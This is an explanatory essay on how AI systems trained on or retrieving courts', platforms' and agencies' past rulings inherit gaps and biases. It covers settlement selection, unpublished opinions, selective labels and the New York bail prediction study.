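# Whose past rulings AI systems learn from in courts, platforms and public agencies

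## How AI systems learn from an institution's past decisions

Courts, online platforms and public agencies decide large numbers of individual cases, such as whether a tenant owes rent, a post breaks the rules or a visitor gets a visa. Most keep some record of the results. Developers use these records to build AI systems, either by training a model on them or by letting a model look up old cases when a new one comes in. The systems then sort new cases, recommend an answer or decide outright. An institution's decision history is its stored record of past decisions on individual cases. A ruling is one decision on one case, whether made by a judge, official, arbitrator or content moderator.

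An AI system that learns from an institution's past decisions can only repeat judgments it was given, so its output depends heavily on which judgments those were.

### Ten rulings, or seven

A hypothetical city housing office must decide whether to accept late applications for rent support. Ten tenants applied about two weeks after the deadline, each with a doctor's note. Officials accepted six and refused four. The office then buys a simple system that compares a new application with similar ones on file and recommends whatever officials did most often. When an eleventh tenant applies two weeks late with a doctor's note, the system recommends acceptance because officials accepted six of the ten similar applications.

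Suppose that three of the six acceptances came from a branch that keeps its files on paper, and nobody entered them into the system. The system then has seven rulings, three acceptances and four refusals, and it recommends refusing the same tenant. If the three missing files had been refusals instead, it would have had six acceptances out of seven. Depending on which three files are missing, the acceptance rate in the system's data can range from 43% to 86%, against a true rate of 60%, even though nobody has changed a ruling or the software.

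Having more rulings helps make up for missing ones, but less than one might hope. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025), a study of the standard method for fitting a straight-line relationship to data, cites earlier work in which removing less than 1% of some datasets significantly altered the fitted model. That research looks for the most damaging subset to remove, and rulings kept only on paper are unlikely to be that subset. But real files tend to be missing particular branches, years or types of case, so the missing rulings may well resemble one another. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proposes a way to predict, without retraining, what a model would have done if a given part of its data had been missing. Its experiments so far are few and use a miniature language model.

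A system's corpus is the collection of texts or records that someone picks for it to learn from or search. The housing office had a decision history of ten rulings and a corpus of seven. A label is the answer attached to a training example. When the examples are past cases, the label is usually the past ruling, here "accepted" or "refused". A precedent is a past ruling that people treat as a guide or a binding rule for later cases. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, borrows an old definition from the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart, under which a precedent can serve as "an example or rule for subsequent cases". The housing system got only examples and no rule about doctors' notes.

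The canon is the set of past rulings that in practice set the standard for new ones, whether or not anyone chose them for that. The housing office's canon is whichever rulings were already typed. The head of the office could instead create one deliberately by reading all ten files, picking the four best reasoned and telling staff to follow them.

Large legal corpora mostly contain whatever decisions were available to collect. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), an eight-terabyte collection of text for training language models, includes American court decisions because they are in the public domain. Colonial judgments qualified on the same basis as recent ones. Much of this material comes from the Caselaw Access Project, which scanned 40,000 printed volumes holding 6.7 million cases from some 360 years, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM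 Training* (2025). The training portion of *Pile of Law* (2022), an earlier legal corpus, has about 630,000 decisions of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals and 1,671 immigration decisions from the Justice Department, a ratio of roughly 377 to one. The ratio presumably reflects what each body had put online; it doesn't measure which claims matter more. *AppellateGen* (2026) draws its Chinese appeal judgments from a single public website, China Judgments Online, and warns that models trained on them might perpetuate past biases related to gender, region or type of crime.

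### Four routes from a ruling to a new case

The least direct route is general pre-training, in which developers train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. The training program treats a judgment in that text as a sequence of words like any other. After each batch of predictions, it slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the correct words more likely. Each judgment therefore leaves a small change spread over billions of weights, rather than a stored record that pairs the facts of the case with its outcome.

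How often a fact appears in the training data largely determines whether a model can recall it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested an open model on 1,197 facts in twelve languages and counted how many training documents mentioned each fact. They found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of that count and the chance of correct recall. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scholarly references, in which models recall much-cited works first and only larger models recall obscure ones. Models should therefore retain usable information about a famous judgment that thousands of later texts quote, but very little about an ordinary one.

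Direct tests on case law point the same way. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) took 1,000 American opinions and asked 21 models, without any search tool, to name the cases each court had relied on. The best score was 6.8 out of 100, though the models date from 2025 or earlier and the scoring required the exact volume and page. On an easier task, naming the case behind an anonymized description, GPT-5-mini scored 74. But a tiny DeepSeek model scored 53, ahead of the far larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42, so it's hard to know what these scores measure. This evidence suggests that a single ruling seldom settles a new case through pre-training. When a ruling does contribute, its influence is hard to show. Kandpal and colleagues describe tracing a model's predictions back to the texts that influenced them as an open research area.

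In training on labelled decisions, past rulings have a more specific use as the answers a model learns to predict. Developers separate the information the decision-maker had in each old case from the decision, which becomes the label. The model predicts the decision from that information, and the training program compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the model's weights. After thousands of rounds, the model can estimate how the institution would decide a new case. Legal researchers call the court version legal judgment prediction, and *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (2026) describes it as the most common way to study court decisions computationally. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), for example, set aside 13,790 Taiwanese criminal judgments for training and 535 for testing.

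Institutions also train AI systems on their own records. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in November 2024 that it uses every decision its human reviewers make to train its enforcement technology. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would cut back on outside moderators and was testing tools built on large language models. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it is beginning to deploy these tools. If fewer people rule on posts, Meta may have to use older human rulings as training labels for longer.

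Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses past decisions more cautiously. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a tool can scan previously reviewed applications to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. Staff check the resulting if-then rules before use. For visitor records, the tool approves eligibility in the most routine cases and sends the rest to officers, who also run the background checks and make the final decision. It never refuses anyone. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists data-derived rules for visitor visas and spousal sponsorship, and officer-written rules for work permit extensions.

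Canada's immigration department told New Canadian Media, for *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that its tools are "primarily rules-based" and do not make or alter decisions. A spokesperson told Daily Hive that the tools "rely on machine learning to spot patterns in past decisions". These descriptions are compatible, since machine learning can derive rules from past approvals. The denial that the tools make decisions is harder to reconcile with the department's list, which classifies automatic eligibility approvals as "automated decision making".

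Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, note that labels applied by people provide the "ground truth" for training and evaluation. If an officer wrongly refused someone, a model that predicts the refusal is therefore scored as correct. One ruling among thousands usually shifts the result only slightly, though the shift is larger where similar cases are rare. Researchers can measure it by retraining the model without that ruling and comparing the results. But *f-INE* (2025) points out that current estimates of such influence vary with chance details of training, such as the order of the examples. An institution may know that its past officers shaped a recommendation and still be unable to identify whose ruling changed the outcome.

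In retrieval, the institution keeps a store of past cases. When a request arrives, a search program finds the most similar cases and adds them to the text that the model processes before answering, usually next to the written policy. The model's weights do not change. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how the recorded outcomes of these cases affect the model's decisions. In one test, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers broken amenities but excludes minor inconveniences. Without past cases, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six runs. The researchers then added three near-copies of the request with facts that called for denial. The model approved the refund in none of six runs when those cases were marked as denied, and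 in all six when they were marked as approved.

Across 65 such requests, DeepSeek's approvals rose by 39.1 percentage points when the researchers switched the three past outcomes from denial to approval. Telling the model to set past outcomes aside weakened the effect, but most of it remained. Four of the seven models in the study shifted their decisions toward the past outcomes. The researchers detected no such shift in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest models in their families.

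The past cases still influenced those larger models. With the outcomes removed, all six Claude and GPT models approved the borderline request less often after seeing cases whose facts called for approval than after seeing cases whose facts called for denial, by 13 to 41 percentage points. Having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to having no water at all. So the choice of which cases to retrieve affects a model's decisions even if it ignores how those cases ended.

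The experiment used requests that DeepSeek had decided both ways, and past cases written to resemble them. When Yao and colleagues replaced those cases with near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the outcomes fell to 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Retrieved rulings thus have the most influence when a request is a close call and closely resembles the past cases. Three rulings can then determine the decision, and an auditor can identify them if the operator keeps a log.

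The most direct way for a system to use past decisions is to match new files against them. When a platform rules that an image or video breaks its policies, it computes a digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and adds it to a store known as a media-matching bank. Software then checks each new upload against the store and applies the ruling to every copy it recognizes, but to no other file. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020) explain in *Algorithmic content moderation* that exact hashes work poorly for this because changing one pixel produces a different hash. Perceptual hashing instead records features such as shapes or sound frequencies, which survive cropping and watermarks. After the Christchurch mosque attack of March 2019, Facebook stored hashes of about 800 versions of the attacker's video. It counted at least 1.5 million uploads of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked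 about 1.2 million of them automatically.

### What lawyers mean by precedent

None of these routes on its own reproduces how a court treats a past ruling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a precedent is part of the law in common-law systems such as those of England and the United States. Later courts must follow it even if they think it wrong, which lawyers call binding authority. With persuasive authority, which is weaker, a court may treat the earlier ruling as a good reason to decide the same way, or decline to follow it. In many civil-law countries, where codes and statutes come first, a single ruling does not bind later courts, but a long, consistent series carries great weight.

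A court's rank determines which other courts must follow its decisions. The UK Supreme Court binds the English Court of Appeal, and a US federal court of appeals binds the federal trial courts in its circuit, but lower courts do not bind higher ones. Most appeal courts must also follow their own earlier decisions unless they overrule them. A precedent is still good law if it has not been overruled or otherwise lost its force. A court that cannot overrule a precedent may be able to distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts. For example, if a precedent requires people to return trust property that someone wrongly gave them, a later court might let a recipient keep the property if they have since used it as security for a loan.

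A typical judgment sets out the facts, the disputed legal question, the reasoning, the holding (the court's answer to that question) and the result (who won). Even when a case is binding, later courts must follow its holding but not remarks made in passing. Most cases create no precedent because the parties agree on the law and dispute only the facts.

*From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) notes that research on predicting judgments typically uses the final outcome as its target. A model trained this way learns to predict the result of a case, but the precedent lies in the holding. Pre-training includes holdings, but mixes them with asides and overruled cases, and the model can learn their rank only where the text mentions it.

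Caputo compares legal precedent to AI training data, but many of the rulings that institutions feed to their systems were never precedents. Meta's *How review teams work* describes reviewers who judge posts one at a time from a queue and can pass hard ones to specialists. It mentions no duty to follow earlier removals. RTÉ reported in March 2026 that Meta's new support assistant would let users see why content was removed. Such an explanation goes to one user, whereas others can cite or challenge a published judgment. Public agencies differ in what they publish. The Board of Veterans' Appeals has published hundreds of thousands of decisions, but a visa refusal ordinarily goes to the applicant and into a file.

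An officer's refusal of an application settles only that application, and the next officer doesn't have to follow it. Once the refusal is used as a label to train an AI system, it helps shape how the system answers applications the first officer will never see. The refusal then has some of the effect of a precedent, though no court or department head decided that it should.

The eleventh tenant at the housing office lost because of a typing backlog, but there are other things to ask about. Which late applications ended in a written ruling, and which in a phone call that nobody recorded? What can the files show about how the refused tenants would have fared with support? If one official was harsher than the rest, or harsher with some tenants, does the system repeat that pattern? Somebody should also know which of the ten rulings the office would stand behind today, who holds the files, and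 whether a tenant's lawyer may read them. If the office finds that one of its four refusals was a mistake, what has to happen before the system stops repeating it?

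## Which disputes leave a written ruling

The three missing files at the housing office were rulings, but most disputes end before anyone rules on them. A tenant with a good claim may not realize she has one, or may decide it isn't worth the trouble. Low-income Americans get inadequate legal help, or none, with around 92% of their civil legal problems, according to an estimate that Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023) cite in *The Law and NLP*. People who say they have experienced discrimination at work seem less likely to complain, see a lawyer or sue than people with almost any other grievance, according to surveys that Siegelman and Donohue (1990) cite in *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*.

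### From a complaint to searchable text

Many of those who do complain settle, so no judge rules on their case. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or lower elsewhere, so American court records probably miss more disputes at this stage than those of most other countries. Other disputes go to private arbitration because the parties signed a contract requiring it. An arbitrator decides the case, but usually only the parties see the award. Commercial publishers print some awards, which their editors choose partly by what they expect subscribers to read.

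*The Behavior of Federal Judges* notes that US federal trial courts decide most cases without a written opinion, often on procedural grounds. When judges do write one, their account of the facts is selective. Mahari and colleagues point out that judges usually tell the facts with the outcome in mind, which makes the outcome look easier to predict than it was from the original file.

The text then has to reach a database in a form that software can read. Some courts issue clean digital files, while others issue scans of badly printed pages, as Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*. US federal court filings are public, but PACER, the online system that holds them, charges for access. As a result, according to Kellogg Insight, nobody knows basic facts such as how often judges waive court fees. Published text can also disappear later, as judgments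 have from China's public database. On Reddit, each forum's moderators decide whether outsiders can see the log of removals.

Siegelman and Donohue estimate that of every 100 employment discrimination cases filed in US federal courts, judges decide perhaps 40 to 60, write a decision in about 35 and submit 12 to 22 for publication. They combined several sources to get these estimates, but they also counted directly how many cases had an opinion that lawyers could find. They searched Lexis, a commercial database that lawyers use, for the docket numbers of all 4,310 such cases filed in the federal trial court for the Chicago area between 1972 and 1986, and found opinions in 867 of them, or 20.1%.

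It matters a great deal why cases drop out. If they did so at random, the remaining fifth would be a fair sample and the gaps would be much less important. Siegelman and Donohue explain that a sample is biased on a feature only if that feature is related to how cases got into the sample. For example, published cases might last longer than average but still include the usual share of women among the claimants.

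### Parties who pick their precedents

One side often has more reason than the other to care which cases a judge decides. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter (1974) divides litigants into repeat players and one-shotters. Repeat players, such as insurers and tax authorities, have many similar cases and little at stake in any one of them. One-shotters, such as an injured driver or a divorcing spouse, rarely go to court and may have a lot at stake when they do.

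For a repeat player, a case can affect both the money at stake and the rule that will govern its later cases. It may therefore pay generously to settle a case that looks likely to produce an unfavorable rule, and fight or appeal one that looks likely to produce a favorable one. A one-shotter has no later cases to consider, and will usually accept a good offer even if winning would have helped other people in the same position. Galanter therefore expected precedents to favor repeat players.

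The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay studied lawsuits by American car dealers against manufacturers that had cancelled their contracts. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling to guide its future conduct. It fought cases where the facts were bad for the dealer and settled cases where the facts favored the dealer. The dealers mostly wanted money, so the manufacturers largely controlled which cases the courts saw.

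Galanter also uses the US government as an example. It took only about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, but appellants in general won two-thirds, so this evidence is weaker than it first looks.

A single settlement can matter a lot when the case would have set a rule. Siegelman and Donohue cite Willie Griggs, whose case against the Duke Power Company reached the Supreme Court in 1971. The Court held that an employer can discriminate by using apparently neutral job requirements that disqualify a disproportionate number of black applicants. Had Griggs settled, the Court might have considered the question later, in a case with less striking facts, and issued a much more modest ruling.

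Galanter called his essay speculative and limited its argument in several ways. Judges' own views and legal tradition also shape the law, though only in the cases that parties bring. He assumed that settlements set no precedent, but noted that lawyers in car-injury cases share settlement figures and treat them somewhat like precedents. Repeat players are not always powerful. He mentioned homeless alcoholics, who are in court constantly and gain nothing from the experience.

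### A thousand claims against one company

Suppose 1,000 people bring claims against the same company. 600 of the claims are strong and would win 80% of the time before a judge, and 400 are weak and would win 20% of the time. The company settles nearly all the claims but is more willing to settle the strong ones.

| | Strong claims | Weak claims | All claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brought | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
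| Would win if a judge decided every claim | 480 | 80 | 560 (56%) |
| Reach a judge | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Win before the judge | 24 | 14 | 38 (38%) |

Claimants win 38% of the judged cases, but they would have won 56% if a judge had decided every claim. If nothing in the files distinguishes strong claims from weak ones, a model trained on the 100 rulings will predict that each claimant has a 38% chance of winning. Its developers wouldn't notice the error, because they would normally test the model on rulings held back from the same collection, where 38% is the correct rate.

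The model does better if the files record what makes a claim strong, because it can then learn the 80% and 20% rates separately, though it has only 30 strong claims to learn from. Seven in ten cases in a retrieval system's store are weak, so a claimant with a middling case may get back mostly defeats. Only the company's own files record the 900 people who settled, 570 of whom had strong claims.

Real claims can follow this pattern, though the numbers above exaggerate the effect. Klerman and Lee describe a study by Studdert and Mello in which experts reviewed medical malpractice files and judged whether the doctor had made an error. The files covered both settled and litigated claims, which researchers can rarely compare. Only 10% of the claims where the experts found an error went to trial, compared with 23% of the rest. If the company in the example took strong and weak claims to judgment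 at those rates, claimants would win about 44% of judged cases, which is still 12 points too low.

However, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) suggests that, in the New York cases it studied, there may be little or no bias in which disputes settle and which reach judgment. The paper uses confidential statements that lawyers file when a case closes, which include settlement amounts. The average settlement was very close to the average judgment, counting cases the plaintiff lost as zero, and the two sets of amounts had a similar spread. But the paper also shows that models that assume selection bias can be adjusted to fit the same data.

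### Why close cases go to trial

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that ordinary bargaining is enough to make tried cases unusual, without anyone planning it. In their model, as Klerman and Lee set it out, every dispute has a position on a line. For a negligence claim, the position represents how careless the defendant was. The law sets a cut-off, and the claimant wins any case at or beyond it.

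Both sides know where the cut-off is, but each has only a rough idea of where their own case lies. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Each side turns its guess into a probability that the claimant will win, and they go to trial if

P_claimant − P_defendant > (C − S) / J

The two P's are each side's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning, J is the damages, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, and S is their combined cost of settling. If the damages are $90,000 and a trial costs $30,000 more than settling, the claimant's estimate has to exceed the defendant's by more than about 33 percentage points for the case to go to trial. If the gap is smaller, both sides would prefer some settlement payment to a trial.

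Suppose the claimant places the case exactly on the cut-off and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower (the standard deviation measures the typical size of their errors). The claimant then estimates a 50% chance of winning and the defendant estimates 16%, a gap of 34 points, which is just enough for a trial. If both guesses were two standard deviations lower, the estimates would be 2.2% and 0.1%. The two sides would disagree about the facts as much as before, but they would settle because both now expect the defendant to win.

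Trials come mostly from close cases. As the parties get better at predicting outcomes, the claimants' win rate at trial approaches 50%, whatever the legal standard and however many good claims people bring. This result assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake, care only about the money they expect to win or lose, and settle whenever a deal would benefit both. If the defendant has more to lose, such as a doctor whose reputation is at risk, the model predicts that claimants will win less than half of trials.

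The prediction of a 50% win rate became famous, but nearly all studies find some other rate, although few of them can test the prediction properly. Judges also dispose of many American cases without a trial. Priest and Klein overlooked these cases when they concluded from a 1% trial rate that about 99% of cases settled. Their more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, holds in nearly all later models and most of the data.

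Later models also explain the company example more directly. In these models, the defendant knows how strong the case is and the claimant doesn't. A defendant who expects to lose accepts the claimant's settlement offer, and one who expects to win refuses it, so claimants do worse at trial than they would if every case were tried.

Klerman and Lee showed that, under plausible assumptions, a researcher can learn something about the law by comparing win rates between judges or over time, so Priest and Klein went too far in arguing that win rates reveal nothing about it. A collection full of close cases should be fairly good for teaching an AI system where the cut-off lies, but it is a poor guide to how often claims succeed.

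### What judges learn from the cases they see

Courts can see a skewed set of disputes even if nobody settles. In the *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics*, Rubin summarizes Gillian Hadfield's 1992 argument that judges see only a biased sample of potential cases, and that this sample depends on the rules already in force. Hadfield concluded that judges cannot move the law toward efficient rules, roughly those whose benefits exceed their costs, even if they want to.

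Suppose a rule requires landlords to fit fire doors, each of which prevents $800 of expected harm. A door costs $200 for 800 of the landlords and $2,000 for another 200, who own awkward old buildings. The first group fits the doors and nobody sues them. The second group doesn't, so every case that reaches court involves a $2,000 door. A careful judge compares the cost with the harm, decides that the doors aren't worth it and drops the rule.

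The average door across all 1,000 landlords costs $560, so the rule was worth keeping. Once the rule is gone, injured tenants have no claim, so neither they nor the landlords with cheap doors come before the court. A model trained on these rulings would learn that fire doors cost too much. More such rulings wouldn't correct this error, because they would all come from the same 200 buildings.

"Cannot" seems too strong, since a lawyer might tell the judge about the other 800 buildings and a legislature could restore the rule. But the example doesn't depend on the judge being biased, and other theorists have reached similar conclusions. In Hylton's model (*Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution*, 2005), the legal standard drifts toward the better-informed side without any effort by judges. Schauer (2006) questions the common belief that courts make better rules when they have a real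 dispute in front of them, and suggests that the particular case may mislead them more than it informs them.

AI tools could reinforce this drift. Koenecke and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which judges rely on a tool trained on biased rulings and then make similarly biased rulings. They note that the original bias may come simply from which courts' documents were easiest to obtain.

### Opinions that never reach the databases

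The share of cases with an opinion on Lexis varies widely between courts. Siegelman and Donohue searched Lexis for random samples of employment discrimination cases, roughly 150 from each of seven federal districts. They found opinions for 30.1% of the cases in the district that includes Manhattan and 24.4% in Philadelphia's, but only 5.5% in Atlanta's and New Orleans's. The New York court accounted for 22.4% of all closed civil cases in the seven districts but 38.5% of the published opinions. A model trained on those opinions would learn disproportionately from New York judges, even though nobody had judged their rulings to be better.

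These figures are old, and publication was rising even then. In the Chicago court, 6% of the cases filed in 1974 led to an opinion on Lexis, compared with 27% of those filed in 1986. More recent work suggests that the problem continued after courts moved to electronic records. In *Mapping the Iceberg*, Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020) compared sources of data on federal trial courts and found that the cases and motions visible varied vastly from one source to another. The choice of source could change a study's findings on how often litigants succeed and on whether judges appointed by presidents of different parties behave differently.

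Appeals courts write more, but they formally publish little of it. Nearly 90% of federal appeals decisions carry the label "unpublished", according to *Invisible Adjudication* (2018). The label means that a decision is not a precedent, though lawyers have been free to cite such decisions since 2007. Many of them are still available on Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases, and scholars widely assumed that these databases held nearly all of them.

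In *Missing Decisions*, McAlister (2021) compared the decisions in Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law with the number of appeals that each court reported deciding on the merits. In most circuits, Westlaw and Lexis lacked at least 25% of the decisions, and Bloomberg Law had similar gaps. Rantanen, in *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, notes that the study relied on the courts' summary tables and left out the Federal Circuit. The exact shares are therefore less certain than if each case had been matched individually, but these limitations would be unlikely to account for a gap this large.

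The missing decisions disproportionately come from appeals by people without lawyers. McAlister (2023) found that thousands of decisions a year in these appeals never appear on free court websites, and so never reach usable databases. Those that do appear are more likely to be unpublished and are roughly a tenth as long as decisions in similar appeals with lawyers. The text available to train a language model would therefore include fewer of these cases, and far fewer words about each.

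The online law journal Jotwell's review of McAlister's work points out that the Justice Department, which takes part in thousands of appeals, has every decision in its own files, while lawyers for immigrants and criminal defendants see only some of them. The department could in principle build an AI system from a more complete set of decisions than its opponents could get from any database.

Legal scholars worried about unrepresentative case law long before anyone trained a language model on it. In *Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI*, Sargeant and Magnusson survey the kinds of bias in legal data, their sources and possible effects, and argue that using case law in generative legal tools calls for closer ethical and legal scrutiny.

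### When leaving cases out makes sense

A judge might reply that publication is supposed to be selective. Thousands of cases apply a settled rule to ordinary facts, and publishing an opinion in each would make the important opinions harder to find. According to *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, a substantial fraction of the cases filed in federal trial courts, many by people without lawyers, have no possible merit and are "just noise in the data".

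This is a good answer if the AI system's job is to find or state the law. Someone who asks which rule governs late applications wants the decision that set the rule, and has little use for 400 others that followed it. But a system that predicts outcomes or sorts everyday claims needs the ordinary cases that publication leaves out, because those are the cases it will handle. Even a meritless claim is useful for training a model to recognize others like it. Developers who want to help people without lawyers also need to know how those people's cases end.

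The reply also depends on published cases having been chosen for their importance, which is doubtful. Siegelman and Donohue describe Susan Olson's study of 90 civil rights cases in Minnesota's federal court, 11 of which produced a published opinion. She found little relationship between how important the lawyers thought a case was and whether it produced one. The publisher West printed any opinion that a federal trial judge submitted. It's also hard to believe that New York's discrimination cases were more than five times as likely as Atlanta's to add something to the law. The Jotwell reviewer, who teaches a criminal appeals clinic, was surprised to find that even decisions overturning a lower court's judgment were missing from the databases.

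Settlement is even harder to defend on these grounds, since a party may settle to avoid an important ruling. Boyd and colleagues conclude that researchers will often need docket sheets, the courts' own lists of what happened in each case, to describe trial courts accurately. Developers could use them to count the cases that ended without an opinion and see which kinds are missing. But docket sheets generally won't show how much a company paid to settle or why it chose to.

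## What past decisions leave unobserved

Suppose the housing office finds its three paper files and enters them, so the system has all ten rulings. A year later the office checks on the six tenants it accepted, and five still have their homes. It can also look up the four it refused, but that won't show how they would have fared with rent support, so the office can't tell whether it refused the right people even with a complete record of its decisions.

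The files show what officials decided and, for some tenants, what happened next. What officials should have decided can differ from both. For example, a tenant may have been entitled to support even if she lost her home despite receiving it. Developers can easily confuse the three, because any of them can serve as a label. *Judging facts, judging norms*, which examines how people label data for systems that judge others, notes that courts use predictions of reoffending to reach judgments about bail, sentencing and probation.

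The law affects how much of a decision such a prediction can settle. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, chose to study bail because the considerations that a prediction leaves out of a bail decision are few and specific. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Sentencing decisions also depend on things like deterrence and remorse, which nobody had measured. They thought it would be foolish to claim that a model improved sentencing just because it predicted reoffending well.

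A model trained on rulings copies officials' mistakes. It can instead be trained on outcomes, such as whether a defendant returned to court or a borrower repaid, but those outcomes are observed only for the defendants officials chose to release and the applicants they chose to lend to.

### Selective labels

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by the same five people as the bail study, deals with how to evaluate predictions when it arises. Let D be the official's decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let Y* be the outcome that would follow a yes. In a bail case, a yes means release, and Y* is 1 if the defendant would then miss court and 0 if they would turn up. Every defendant has a Y*, but the record holds it only where D = 1.

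The developer wants to know P(Y* = 1 | X), the chance that a defendant whose file contains the facts X would miss court. But the record gives P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance for defendants with the same facts whom a judge released. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) point out in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that a model's error rate on the labelled cases can differ from its error rate on everyone, however many cases the record holds. Testing the model on other released defendants won't reveal this difference, for the same reason that testing the company's judged claims against each other revealed no problem.

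The usual correction is to reweight the observed cases. Suppose 100 defendants come before a judge. Fifty have a clean record, and the judge releases 40 of them, 4 of whom miss court. The other 50 have missed court before, and the judge releases 10 of them, 4 of whom miss court again. Among the 50 people released, 16% missed court. To represent all 100 defendants, each released defendant with a clean record counts as 1.25 people (50/40), and each one who had missed court before counts as 5 (50/10). The reweighted estimate is that 5 + 20 = 25 of the 100 would miss court if all were released. This estimate is right as long as the judge chose more or less at random among people with the same kind of record.

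Now suppose the judge saw something that isn't in the file. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of gang tattoos. Take 100 young defendants with identical files, 20 of whom have a tattoo. If released, 12 of the tattooed defendants would miss court, compared with 8 of the other 80. The judge jails all 20 with tattoos, so the record shows 80 releases and 8 missed dates, or 10%. Because the files are identical, every released defendant gets the same weight, and the estimate stays at 10%. The true rate is 20%, so an office that released all 100 would see twice as many missed dates as it expected.

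Reweighting can fail even when the file contains everything the judge saw. Each case's weight is 1 divided by the chance of a yes, so the weight is undefined when that chance is zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, which would leave no released defendants to represent them.

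### Bail in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues had data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose cases reached a bail decision. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict missed court dates from age, current charge and criminal record.

Some of the findings did not depend on guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The model estimated that the riskiest 1% of defendants had a 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed court. So either judges had misjudged the risk, or they understood it and were very reluctant to jail anyone.

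The researchers used differences in leniency to tell these explanations apart. A defendant's judge depended mostly on who was working that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse saw similar defendants. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to this method, explains that assignment must be random and that the decision-maker must affect the outcome only through the decision. The most lenient fifth of New York judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had ranked defendants as the model did, all of its extra jailings could have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did.

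To compare the model with the judges directly, the researchers started with the people whom the lenient judges had released. They had the model select the riskiest of them for jail until the jailing rate matched that of the next, stricter group of judges. All of these people had actually been free, so the researchers knew who had missed court dates. The stricter judges had 9.9% fewer missed dates than the lenient ones. With the same amount of extra jailing, the model's choices would have produced 20.1% fewer.

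The study's best-known figures rest on more assumptions. They come from a simulation in which the model ranks all defendants and judges always follow the ranking. Missed court dates fall by 24.7% if the share of defendants in jail stays the same, or the share in jail falls by 42.0% if the number of missed court dates stays the same. This policy releases some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files, which is the step that goes wrong in the tattoo example.

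The researchers tested a near-worst case by assuming that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The reduction in missed dates fell to about 14%, which is 58% of the original estimate, and the reduction in jailing fell to about 19%, which is 44% of the original. Both effects are still big. The researchers also checked whether the lenient judges were better at reading people. A model trained only on defendants released by those judges predicted outcomes about equally well for defendants released by stricter judges, which suggests the lenient judges weren't better.

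The researchers also built a second model to predict what judges would decide, and released defendants in the order it suggested. It beat the judges by a wide margin. If judges had made good use of what they saw in the courtroom, a model that imitated them without this information should have done worse. It seems that what they saw mostly made their decisions worse. A model trained on rulings can therefore improve on the people who made them by averaging out their inconsistencies, though it can't remove a mistake that most of them share.

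In a later study of New York bail decisions, reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. This lower bound is consistent with the earlier results, but it is a much weaker claim than that a model would outperform nearly every judge.

### Filling in the blanks

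De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in some missing outcomes where officials agree. If officials' past decisions indicate that they would almost never say yes to a certain kind of case, the method treats their judgment as correct and fills in the outcome they feared or expected. It then uses reweighting for the remaining cases.

They tried this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child went into out-of-home care within two years. Filling in outcomes made almost no difference to measured accuracy, probably because workers were rarely confident enough about dismissing a call. It helped much more in a modified dataset with many confident dismissals, but the researchers had built that dataset so that those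 dismissals were correct.

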